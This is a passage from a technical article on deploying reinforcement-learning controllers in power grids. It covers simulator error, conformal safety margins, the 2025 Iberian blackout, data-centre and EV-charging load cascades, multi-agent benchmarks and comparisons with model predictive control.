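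RL2Grid also treats overloads differently from real operators. It disconnects a line once it has been overloaded for more than two steps, or ten minutes, whereas Marchesini and colleagues note that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. An agent might learn to use those ten minutes as extra capacity, much as the fish used its flutter. They conclude that the simulators must become more realistic before anyone can finish developing a working product. Grid2Op's documentation describes it as a research platform that nobody has tested in production.

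Simulators for load management often simplify even more. The fast model in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) treats every device in a virtual power plant as if it were connected at one point. A detailed model of the local network adds losses and limits on voltage and line loading. When a command would break one of these limits, the software reduces it. The missing energy may later leave cars without enough charge, make rooms uncomfortable, or force the operator to buy power at a more expensive hour. A policy trained only on the fast model doesn't learn to account for these losses and limits.

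Even an accurate grid model gives wrong answers if its inputs are wrong. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, tested switching plans from an agent that had won RTE's 2022 competition. They made each plan for one forecast, then tested it with different wind output. In two tests, all wind output was 10% higher or lower than forecast. In two others, it was 25% higher in one half of the grid and 25% lower in the other.

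More than 75% of the switching actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made it much worse, with overloads that the team, from the Austrian company enliteAI, calls potentially disastrous. An average over all the actions would have made the plans look robust. The team expects savings to be lower on a real grid than in simulation.

### Measuring the error

Engineers can reduce model error by estimating the plant's parameters from measurements, a process called system identification. The fish team first moved the tail in air at four frequencies and measured the force needed. The tail was almost four times as stiff as in the idealised model. The team then used recorded swims to fit 15 coefficients for the water, and tested them on runs left out of the fit.

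Fitting can also hide an error. In an early version, the simulated fish swam backwards when given a forward stroke, because its mass was distributed wrongly and the fit had compensated with implausible water coefficients. The team fixed this by taking the masses from the design drawings. Grid engineers face the same risk if they fit many unknown parameters at once, so they should measure separately whatever they can.

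A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real device to a simulated plant. In a test of an inverter, for example, a fast computer simulates the grid and calculates the voltage at the inverter's terminals. An amplifier produces that voltage, and sensors feed the inverter's measured current back into the simulation. The test exposes delays, software faults and protection settings that a model of the inverter left out, and engineers can simulate a short circuit without endangering anyone. But the rest of the grid is still simulated, and testing a single inverter doesn't show how large numbers of inverters interact.

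Such a test would have helped the fish team, which measured its motor properly only after the pool trials. The motor model used in training had a typical angle error of 3.6°, while the later model's was 1.0°. The policy still worked, which suggests that feedback can correct a good deal of model error when the action set keeps the robot in familiar conditions.

Engineers can also find out where a policy fails by testing it in stages, each closer to the real system. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested agents in simulation, then with real inputs, and finally on a complete physical system. The agent trained in simulation scored below 0.03 in both of the later stages, on a scale where 1 normally represents human performance. Because it already failed with real inputs, better modelling of the physical equipment alone would not have been enough.

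On a working plant, the agent can run alongside the existing controller, which still operates the plant. The agent receives live measurements and chooses commands, but the software only records them. This tests the agent on real sensor faults, late data and unusual weather at almost no risk. Engineers can also review every case where the agent's commands differed from the operators'.

A parallel run cannot show what the agent's commands would have done, because the plant responded to someone else's. If the agent would have opened a line at noon, only a simulation can estimate what would have happened that afternoon. A parallel run can also miss rare events. Something that happens once in five years on average has only an 18% chance of occurring during a one-year trial.

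Parallel running produces data for checking the simulator. Engineers can give the existing controller's commands to the simulator and compare the results with the plant's. They can also let the controller run freely in the simulator and check whether it behaves as it does in reality. Singh's audit supports the second test. Singh adjusted a working simulator in 18 ways to fit new data. Every version predicted one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, but the policies from 13 of them failed to walk. Choosing the version with the best short-term accuracy would have led engineers to one of those 13.

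Running a trusted walking policy inside each simulator ranked the simulators much better, and the results correlated at about 0.8 with how well new policies walked. All the simulators were versions of the same original, though, so the test may only have measured how much each differed from it. Most plants already have a trusted controller they could use for this kind of test.

Robotics researchers can also test policies directly on the robot. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes methods that use a few such trials, usually fewer than 25, to learn which policies the simulator represents accurately, then restrict training to those policies. With this approach, a six-legged robot with a damaged leg learned to walk again in 25 trials, without any change to the simulator. These methods exclude any policy that works well in reality but that the simulator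 misrepresents. They also require a physical system that can survive the trials.

### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Once engineers have measured the simulator's errors, they can add a margin for them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing its size without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) applies it to predictions of grid frequency:

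1. Run the controller through n scenarios, and record the largest prediction error in each, relative to the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.
2. Sort the n results from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable risk ε, and set the margin from the result in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For a new scenario, the margin then covers every prediction error with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With 99 scenarios and a risk ε of 5%, the engineer uses the 95th result. The engineer takes only one result from each scenario because errors a few seconds apart are closely related and don't count as separate evidence. Very small risks require a lot of data, with at least 9,999 scenarios needed for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

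The guarantee holds only if the new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones and the same controller runs the plant. An agent that replaces the conventional controller breaks the second condition. It may take the plant into states where the simulator is less accurate, so the margin has to be wider.

One way to widen it uses probabilities. Suppose the new policy makes any possible course of events at most k times as likely as the old one did. Then

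P_new( error > margin ) ≤ k · P_old( error > margin )

If k is 5 and the acceptable risk is 5%, the engineer has to use the margin for a risk of 1%. With 99 scenarios, that margin is the largest error on record. But even if the new policy is at most 2% more likely than the old one to give any particular command, k can reach 1.02²⁸⁸, or about 300, over a day of 288 five-minute decisions. The engineer would then need records from at least 5,999 days, or more than 16 years. If the new policy gives commands that the old one never gave, k has no upper limit and old records alone can't provide a margin.

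Engineers can instead assume that the simulator's error grows only gradually as commands move away from those on record. Suppose a network company screens new voltage-control policies in a simulator, and the voltage must stay within 5% of nominal. Based on the simulator's past errors under the existing controller, its engineers set a margin of 0.8 percentage points. The new policies' reactive-power commands differ from past ones by up to 200 kilovars, and the engineers believe that each 100 kilovars adds at most 0.3 points of error. They therefore widen the margin by 0.6 points, to 1.4, and reject every policy whose simulated voltage deviates from nominal by more than 3.6%.

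The wider margin causes false alarms. A policy with a simulated deviation of 4% passes with the original margin but fails with the wider one. If the simulator's real error for that policy is only 0.3 points, the company has rejected a safe policy. If the new commands were 1,400 kilovars away from past ones, the margin would be 5 points and almost every policy would fail. The 0.3-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation because it describes commands that nobody has tried. In the town example, the fitted model's error grew slowly at first and then very fast.

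*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces the single margin with a function γ(x, u), which bounds the average error separately for each state x and command u. A filter could then restrict commands more near voltage collapse than on a night with low demand. The bound holds with a stated confidence, but it too depends on how quickly behaviour can change between the tested points.

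Engineers can find the dangerous region by searching for conditions in which a policy fails. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) does this but keeps the results separate from the data used to estimate risk. Estimating risk requires a representative sample. If half of the test days were chosen because they nearly caused a failure, engineers can't use them to estimate how often failures would occur in a normal year.

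An easier approach is to train several networks and use their disagreement as the margin, as the DeepMind and Trane team did in its cooling trials. In Singh's tests, disagreement ranked errors well but was far too small. A range of one standard deviation should contain about 68% of results, but it contained 4.6%. The cooling agent's estimates may have been better because it used ten separate networks, while Singh's five predictors shared most of one. Engineers still have to compare such a margin with real errors before relying on it.

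### What each position can claim when the model is wrong

Engineers need to know how large the simulator's error could be. The unstable deviation from the earlier sections grows by 20% per step and is recoverable below 5. If engineers know only that the growth is between 15% and 25%, they can plan for the worst case. With a push of 1 unit, the boundary becomes 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, so the guarantee still holds, but over a smaller operating range.

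Now suppose growth is really 25% but the engineers are sure that it is 20%. Their filter allows a deviation of 4.5. From there, even a full push lets it rise to 4.6, then 4.8, and after 12 steps it passes 10, where damage begins. The five positions differ in what remains true in such a case:

| Position | Error within a known bound | Error of unknown size |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate simulator | The policy copes with the whole range, as far as training and tests covered it | The policy worked in the simulator |
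| Limited commands | Commands stay in range, and so does the plant if the limits allow for the error | Commands stay in range |
| Independent protection | Protection acts at its threshold, early enough to prevent damage | Protection acts at its threshold, perhaps too late |
| Check or proof | The plant stays within its limits, with less room to operate | The model stays within its limits |
| Human decision | The operator sees the range of possible results | The operator can compare the prediction with other evidence, if there is time |

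When the simulator's error is unknown, independent protection still supports the most useful safety claim, because a relay responds to the plant itself. However, engineers set the relay's threshold and delay using a model of how quickly harm develops. Limits on commands work equally well on a plant where someone has physically tested the extremes, such as the coldest permitted water in a cooling system.

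Whether a power grid simulator is accurate enough depends on which limit it is used to check. Operators can compare predicted and measured line flows every day, so they can put a reasonable bound on the simulator's error in ordinary conditions. A filter that keeps line loadings below their limits with a suitable margin is therefore fairly trustworthy. Operators have much less evidence about how thousands of inverters will respond in the second after a short circuit. A filter built on a steady-state model can't ensure safety during that second, so the grid has to depend on relays and automatic controls.

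## Do protected parts make a protected grid?

Protecting each piece of equipment does not necessarily protect the grid as a whole. Most relays and automatic controls protect one piece of equipment or one site. For example, a solar plant disconnects when its voltage gets too high, and a data centre switches to backup power when its voltage dips. Each disconnection changes the voltage and power flows elsewhere on the grid, so a fail-safe that protects one plant can push another over its limit.

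### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. No learning agent caused the blackout, which left more than 50 million people without electricity, some for up to 16 hours. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, attributes it to a combination of weak voltage control, unsuitable protection settings and slow manual switching.

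The voltage rose because the grid had more reactive power than its equipment could absorb. Long high-voltage lines produce reactive power and use up less of it when they carry little current, so lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Power plants can absorb the surplus, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high. But Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbed 20 megavars while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 megavars when its output fell to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high.

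In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's 472-page report, describes what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units by 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect |
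| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
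| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, still exporting a constant amount of power, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose for the plants that were still running. A simple model shows when such a cascade stops. Suppose that every megawatt lost raises the voltage enough to disconnect another g megawatts. If g is below 1, an initial loss L grows to

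L + gL + g²L + … = L ÷ (1 − g)

With g at 0.5, the loss of 355 megawatts near Granada would have grown to 710 megawatts before stopping. With g at 0.9, it would have reached 3,550 megawatts, and with g at 1 or more, the cascade would not have stopped by itself. The value of g depends on how close the other plants are to their thresholds and how much reactive power the grid can still absorb, and an engineer cannot learn either by checking the protection of one plant.

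Some plants disconnected too early. The panel found that some protection thresholds were set below the required voltage and that some devices acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. According to the slides on the panel's earlier factual report, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the transformer near Granada disconnected when its high-voltage side was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's 435-kilovolt limit. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) attributes such disconnections to overvoltage on the plants' 220-kilovolt side, caused by fast voltage changes on the 400-kilovolt side of the shared substations that connect many renewable plants to the main grid. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in the findings, paid EPRI, an American research institute, for the review.

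Correct settings would have made the cascade less likely, but the rules left little safety margin. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts, while the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A plant could therefore obey every rule and still disconnect at or just above the highest voltage the grid operator was allowed to use. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

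Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers helps restore the frequency, but it also reduces flow on the lines, which EPRI notes can make high voltage worse.

Operators had too little time to intervene. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. The cascade could no longer be stopped about 21 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected. The panel recommends conventional remedies, including reactors that switch automatically, renewable plants that respond to voltage, and checks on protection settings.

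### Data centres that disconnect together

Large customers can cause a similar problem by disconnecting suddenly, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage. In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts at once. NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss* reports that grid operators had not anticipated this loss. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not of so much demand.

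Two sensible automatic systems combined to cause most of the loss. After a fault, a line's circuit breaker typically opens and then closes again to test whether the fault has gone. If it hasn't, the voltage dips again. The data centres counted these dips and typically switched to backup power after three within a minute. They then stayed on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. According to POWER Magazine, about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected on the third dip and did not return for hours. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to bring it down.

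Later events were larger. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* cites NERC's chief engineer on a loss of 1,800 megawatts in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. The protection removed the fault correctly, but many data centres then disconnected, with an initial drop of 2,970 megawatts, according to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the total at 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event in PJM's history. The data centres switched to their own generators, as their owners intended. PJM (2026) reports that operators had to respond quickly to the rise in voltage and frequency, but that the grid had no problems they could not resolve.

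These events weaken the protection that the N-1 criterion provides against the loss of a single generator or line. If hundreds of buildings have similar settings, one voltage dip can disconnect them all, so planners have to treat them as one very large piece of equipment.

Regulators are now writing rules for the group as well as for each site. Patel (2026) reports in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* that FERC told NERC in July 2026 to prepare mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM has considered a ride-through requirement, which obliges a site to stay connected through a brief disturbance.

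### How 10,000 chargers create a new peak

Load management can make devices act together even when nothing is wrong with the grid. For example, a town might have 10,000 electric cars. Each charger can draw at most 7 kilowatts, and each car needs 14 kilowatt-hours, or two hours of charging at full power. The town's substation can carry 60 megawatts. Other demand takes 30 megawatts in the evening and 20 after 11 pm.

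Without load management, drivers plug in at different times. Suppose 2,000 arrive every hour between 5 and 10 pm and start charging immediately. From 7 pm, about 4,000 cars are charging at any moment and draw 28 megawatts. The substation carries 58 megawatts in total, just below its limit.

Now suppose the electricity price drops at 11 pm and every charger delays charging until then. All 10,000 start together and draw 70 megawatts. Other demand brings the substation's load to 90 megawatts, 50% above its capacity. No charger has exceeded its own limit, and each owner pays the lowest available price.

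A pause can cause an overload in the same way. Suppose a load-management program on the ordinary evening stops all charging from 7 to 8 pm to help with a shortage elsewhere. The 4,000 cars that were charging still need their energy, and another 2,000 arrive during the pause. At 8 pm, all 6,000 start charging together and draw 42 megawatts, which brings the substation to 72 megawatts, 20% above its limit. The overload lasts until 10 pm because new cars arrive as fast as others finish. Engineers call this a rebound peak.

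An agent rewarded only during the pause would not learn to avoid the rebound. To teach it this, the simulator has to include the energy each car still needs, and the reward has to cover the hours after the pause.

The risk grows with the number of identical devices. If a million such chargers stopped at the same voltage threshold, the grid would lose 7,000 megawatts of demand at once, nearly twice the loss in Virginia in July 2026.

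### Ways to spread the load

The most direct remedy is a shared limit, which applies to the total instead of to each charger. After 11 pm, the substation has 40 megawatts to spare, so

u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀,₀₀₀ ≤ 40 megawatts

where each u is the power of one charger. An equal split allows 4 kilowatts per car. All the cars then finish by 2:30 am, and the substation never carries more than 60 megawatts. Engineers could also set a permanent limit of 3 kilowatts per charger. This would be safe even in the evening and needs no communication, but it slows down charging on nights when there is plenty of capacity.

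With a randomised return, each charger picks its own start time. If the 10,000 chargers choose at random between 11 pm and 3 am, about 5,000 are on at the busiest time and draw 35 megawatts. The standard deviation is only about 50 cars, or 0.35 megawatts, so the chargers will practically never draw 40 megawatts. But the choices must be independent. If the manufacturer gives every charger the same sequence of random numbers, they will all start at the same time.

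A staggered response assigns charging times in advance. One group of 5,000 cars could charge from 11 pm to 1 am and a second from 1 to 3 am. A few minutes of random delay within each group would prevent a sudden jump of 35 megawatts.

A coordinator collects each car's needs and departure time, then divides the available power. It can charge a car that leaves at 2 am before one that leaves at 8.

| Method | Highest load on the substation | Last car finished | Communication needed |
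|---|---|---|---|
| All respond to the 11 pm price | 90 MW | 1:00 am | Price only |
| Permanent limit of 3 kW | 50 MW | 3:40 am | None |
| Equal shares of the shared limit | 60 MW | 2:30 am | Current share |
| Random start over four hours | About 55 MW | 5:00 am | None beyond the price |
| Two groups | 55 MW | 3:00 am | Group assignment |
| Coordinator using all spare capacity | 60 MW | 2:30 am | Two-way |

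None of these methods adds capacity. After the 7 pm pause, the substation has only 2 megawatts to spare until 10 pm, and the delayed charging requires 28 megawatt-hours. Restarting the chargers gradually over half an hour would still overload the substation. Most of the charging has to wait until after 10 pm, and a coordinator can arrange this because it tracks how much energy is still to be delivered.

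A coordinator also brings a risk, because one wrong command can reach every charger. The substation therefore still needs its own protection, and each charger needs a safe rule for when it loses contact. Falling back to 3 kilowatts would work at any hour in this town, but resuming at 7 kilowatts could overload the substation. The SAGEflex team doubts that one computer could schedule millions of devices. A compromise is to give each neighbourhood a share of the limit and let a local coordinator or a group of agents divide it.

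### Why learning makes coordination harder

The chargers above follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out what they will do together. Learning agents keep changing their rules. For any one of them, the other agents are part of the environment. The probability that agent i's command aᵢ leads from state s to state s′ is

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the commands of all the other agents, π₋ᵢ for their policies, and the sum runs over everything the others might do. P describes the grid and may stay the same for years, but Pᵢ changes whenever another agent updates its policy. Experience that agent i collected last month may therefore be wrong today.

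Suppose each charger's agent can start charging at 11 pm or 1 am and pays more when the substation is crowded. On the first night, all the agents choose 11 pm, pay a high price, and learn that 1 am would have been cheaper. If they all update their policies the next day, they move the 90-megawatt peak to 1 am, and the following night they may move it back. If only 1,000 agents switch each day, the two groups are equal after five days, and no agent would pay less by switching.

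A shared penalty is also hard for agents to learn from. One charger's 7 kilowatts is less than 0.01% of the 90-megawatt peak, so the penalty gives its agent almost no information about the effect of its own choice.

Developers often deal with both problems by training the agents together. During training, a central critic receives the state of the whole grid and every agent's commands, but in service each agent acts on its own measurements. This helps as long as the agents keep the policies they learned together. If a charger company later retrains its agents, tests of the old combination no longer show how the new one will behave.

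### The MARL2Grid-TR benchmark

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well current methods handle several agents on a transmission grid. Researchers at MIT, RTE and other institutions built it on Grid2Op. It has three grids, with 14, 36 and 118 substations, and divides each into areas with strong internal connections. Eleven agents control the switching on the largest grid, with action sets ranging from 52 to 65,706 actions.

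In a separate set of tasks, the agents change power output instead of switches. Area agents limit renewable generation and operate batteries, while another agent adjusts the other generators across the grid. Researchers can let agents observe the whole grid or only their own area. Every agent receives the same safety cost for an overloaded line or lost demand anywhere on the grid.

The main measure is survival, the average share of a run for which the grid keeps operating. A run lasts four weeks on the smallest grid and one week on the largest. On two years of test data, the results were:

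| Controller | Switching, 14 substations | Power output, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Fixed rule that reconnects lines | – | 34% |
| Several agents, best method | 79% | 58% |
| Several agents, weakest method | 4% | 25% |
| One agent that sees the whole grid | 38% | 67% |
| Several agents with a limit on lost demand and split grids | 19% | – |
| Several agents with a limit on overloads | 4% | – |

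A team of agents can do better than a single agent. On the small grid, the best team survived about twice as long as the single agent. On the large grid, the team also learned faster, but the single agent overtook it after about 10 million training steps. The best team there still kept the grid running for only about four days of the week on average.

Adding safety limits to the training with the Lagrangian method gave promising results on the limits themselves, but the better of the constrained teams kept the grid running for about as long as doing nothing did. Letting agents act only when a line is close to overload helps a single agent, but it reduced the survival of switching teams to about 20%. Marchesini and colleagues think it left the agents too few chances to practise changes that several of them have to make together.

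On the largest grid, even the best method failed at switching. An agent that reduced the load on lines in its own area often overloaded lines far away, which did not happen on the smallest grid. A team of agents that works on a small test grid may therefore fail on a real one. The agents also struggled to connect a delayed, shared penalty with their own earlier commands.

These were standard algorithms without a safety filter, so improved designs may do much better. But because the simulator leaves out fast voltage changes, even a team that survived every run would not have been tested against a cascade like the one in Spain.

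### One safety check for many agents

A central filter can correct all the agents' commands together. Shi, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer for Active Voltage Control*, tested one on simulated local networks, where each agent controls the reactive power of a solar inverter. A neural network, which the team trained on the results of random commands, predicts the next voltage at every connection point. If any voltage would leave the range from 0.95 to 1.05 of nominal, the filter solves

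minimise ½‖Δa‖² subject to 0.95 + δ ≤ V + GΔa ≤ 1.05 − δ

Here Δa contains the corrections to the agents' commands, V contains the predicted voltages, and δ is a safety margin. The matrix G, which comes from the neural network, gives the effect of each command on each voltage.

For example, suppose the predicted voltage at one house is 1.06, and δ is zero. A full-scale change in the first inverter's command moves that voltage by 0.02, and one in the second by 0.01. The filter changes the commands by 0.4 and 0.2 of full scale, which lowers the voltage by the required 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01. If each inverter corrected for the whole excess, the two would lower the voltage by 0.02. Ten inverters doing so would lower it by 0.10, to 0.96, and a few more would push it below the lower limit.

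The team tested networks with 33, 141 and 322 connection points and 6, 22 and 38 agents, using three years of real demand and solar data. It measured the share of time steps in which every voltage was within range. On the smallest network, the filter achieved about 95% in almost every month, which none of the unfiltered methods did. On the largest, it raised the share to about 80% between May and August, when strong sunshine made control hardest. This was a large improvement, but it still left at least one voltage out of range in about a fifth of the time steps. The filter relies on a learned prediction and a straight-line approximation, so it cannot guarantee that voltages stay within range.

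The filter also needs measurements from every agent at every step. To avoid this, the team trained agents to imitate the filter's corrections using only local measurements. On the two smaller networks, these agents could do better than the filter. On the largest, they did better than ordinary agents but worse than the filter, so the filter was most valuable where it needed the most communication. If communication failed there, the inverters would need a safe local rule, such as the limited-slope voltage rules that Cui and colleagues proved stable.

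## Does a constrained agent still beat conventional control?

Action limits, fallback controllers and safety filters take work to build and restrict what the agent can do, so engineers can fairly ask whether a learning agent is worth the effort. The agent is hardest to justify where engineers have a good model of the system. A safety filter needs that model to predict the result of each command, but engineers could instead use it to choose the command directly.

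### Conventional control with a model

Model predictive control (MPC) makes a new plan at every step. Starting from the plant's present state x₀, it solves

minimise cost(x₀, u₀) + cost(x₁, u₁) + … over the next N steps

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with every state and command within its limits

The controller carries out only the first command, u₀, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. The predictive safety filter works almost the same way, but it selects the command closest to the agent's instead of the one that minimizes the controller's objective function.

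For example, suppose a battery currently stores 40 kilowatt-hours, charges at up to 20 kilowatts, and must store 80 kilowatt-hours four hours from now. The forecast prices for those hours are 30, 10, 20 and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. MPC plans to charge in the second and fourth hours, which costs €5, while charging immediately would cost €8. If, after two hours, the forecast price for the last hour rises to 25 cents, MPC replans and charges in the third hour instead. MPC needs no training, and an engineer can change the requirement by editing one number.

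Optimal power flow (OPF) applies the same idea to a grid, usually at a single moment. If generator i produces gᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per megawatt-hour, the problem is to

minimise c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + …

subject to the power-flow equations, with every generator, line and voltage within its limits

Engineers can add the N-1 criterion as further constraints. If no schedule satisfies all the limits, a solver for the linear version of the problem can prove it, whereas a policy would still produce a command.

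Both methods depend on the accuracy of their models. In the example of the line that feeds a town, an optimiser using the fitted model would have pushed the voltage too low, just as the agent did. But people can read an optimiser's model and constraints directly, which they can't do with a policy.

### Where learning has an advantage

The case for learning is strongest in switching, because the number of possible grid layouts is enormous. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) reports that a test grid with 118 substations has up to 2⁵³² layouts. Adding these choices to OPF produces a problem that no known method solves both exactly and efficiently. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), many existing solvers are slow, allow only a few substations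 to change, ignore voltage, or treat each moment separately although one switching action affects the next.

A trained policy can also respond very quickly, because most of the computation happens during training. This matters on a tokamak such as TCV, where there is little time between commands to solve an optimisation problem from scratch.

Learning can also help when the available model is poor. Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, cite their earlier tests on two simulated sites that combined several forms of energy, where trained agents could match or outperform linear MPC. A linear model cannot fully represent equipment whose efficiency changes with its output, so the result doesn't show that learning would beat MPC with a more detailed model.

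MPC can also use a learned model. The agent in the DeepMind and Trane cooling trials used learned predictions much as short-horizon MPC does, so the choice is often which parts of a controller to learn.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network in 2019 to encourage research on learned grid control. Entrants submit an agent that has to keep a simulated grid running, in later editions through maintenance and random line failures. The account by van der Sar and colleagues shows how much the winners relied on other methods:

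| Competition | What the winner used | Other leading entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, two winners | One used a policy alone, and the other simulated its policy's best suggestions | – |
| Spring 2020 | A policy chose substation layouts, while rules decided when and where to act | – |
| Summer 2020 | A search program tested the policy's suggestions | A rule-based system with 200 actions came second in one of two tracks |
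| 2021 | A policy, simulated sequences of actions, operating rules and emergency redispatch | Second place simulated all of its 208 actions and took the best |
| 2022 | A policy, simulation and a redispatch optimiser | Second and third place used no learned policy |
| 2023 | A policy combined with a redispatch optimiser | Second place used a very similar design |

The 2019 winner used only a policy, but its grid had just 14 substations. Every later winner used simulation or fixed rules. The second-place team in 2022 also tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on its search program.

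The 2022 winner, by Dorfer and colleagues at enliteAI, used a version of AlphaZero, the algorithm known for playing chess and Go. During training, the policy guides a tree search that tries sequences of switching actions in the simulator, then learns to favour the actions the search selected. The team replaced AlphaZero's learned estimate of future reward with a hand-written formula, which made training faster and gave better results with the team's limited computing power.

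The team tested several controllers on 52 simulated weeks, each with ten different sequences of line failures. Apart from redispatch, the controllers could use curtailment, which means reducing the output of wind and solar plants:

| Controller | Share of steps survived | Average redispatch and curtailment | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19.2% | 0 MW | 9 ms |
| Redispatch optimiser | 74.5% | 989 MW | 31 ms |
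| Search through 2,000 switching actions | 61.1% | 0 MW | 153 ms |
| Policy's first choice | 50.4% | 0 MW | 13 ms |
| Best of the policy's top 25, after simulation | 65.3% | 0 MW | 34 ms |
| Policy with the redispatch optimiser | 82.1% | 396 MW | 53 ms |

The policy alone did worse than plain search, but with a quick simulation of its top 25 suggestions, it did better than the search and took less than a quarter of the time. The search picks the action with the best immediate result, so the policy had probably learned which actions also help later.

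The combined controller survived longest and needed 40% as much redispatch and curtailment as the optimiser alone. This is good evidence that adding switching to redispatch helps, but weaker evidence that learning does. The test did not include plain search combined with the redispatch optimiser, so some of the improvement may have come from having both kinds of action.

A follow-up test by Fuxjäger and colleagues has the same gap. It covered about 245 simulated days with overloads but no random line failures. A controller that gave equal preference to switching and redispatch needed about a fifth as much redispatch as the optimiser alone. It left 0.39% of the original overload, compared with 0.68% for redispatch alone and 5.2% for switching alone.

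Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) is the company's account of a similar entry. Van der Sar and colleagues rank the entry second in 2023, whereas Artelys reports first place on the final leaderboard of an edition that RTE organised with the Île-de-France region. Its developers used search to find good switching actions, trained a network to imitate the search, and then improved the network with reinforcement learning. An optimiser handled redispatch, and the software simulated actions before carrying them out. The agent scored 64.96 overall, against 64.11 for the next entry. It scored slightly lower than that entry on operating the grid, but won because it was better at warning when it would be unable to cope with a line failure.

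### How far simple rules go

On a small grid, a controller that tries every action is hard to beat. Van der Sar and colleagues compared a learned policy with a greedy program on a grid with 14 substations. The greedy program simulates every available action and takes the one that gives the lowest peak line loading. Without random line failures, the greedy program completed every test run, while the policy completed 78.6%. Combining the best training choices raised the policy's result to 94%, and one variant reached 97.8%. With random line failures, neither controller completed a run. The greedy program survived 9.0% of the time steps, and the best learned policy 8.6%.

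The policy responded in 2 milliseconds and the greedy program in 370. That difference hardly matters when the next decision is five minutes away, but it grows with the size of the grid. The greedy program had 133 actions to test, so each took about 2.8 milliseconds. At that speed, testing the roughly 73,000 switching actions on the 118-substation grid would take 3.4 minutes, and testing every sequence of two would take nearly six months. A full N-1 check would multiply the time by almost 200. More processors would help with single actions, but long sequences require some way to narrow down which actions to test.

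Learning can improve on conventional control without reinforcement learning. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, trained a network to copy two rule-based programs on a 14-substation grid. One program was greedy, and the other also simulated line failures to find actions that would leave the grid secure. In tests with unplanned outages, the second program completed 92.4% of days and took 4.7 seconds per decision. The network alone completed 86.3% and took about half a millisecond per decision. A hybrid of the two, in which the network made most of the choices and the simulations corrected its mistakes, completed 95.2% and took less than a tenth of a second per decision.

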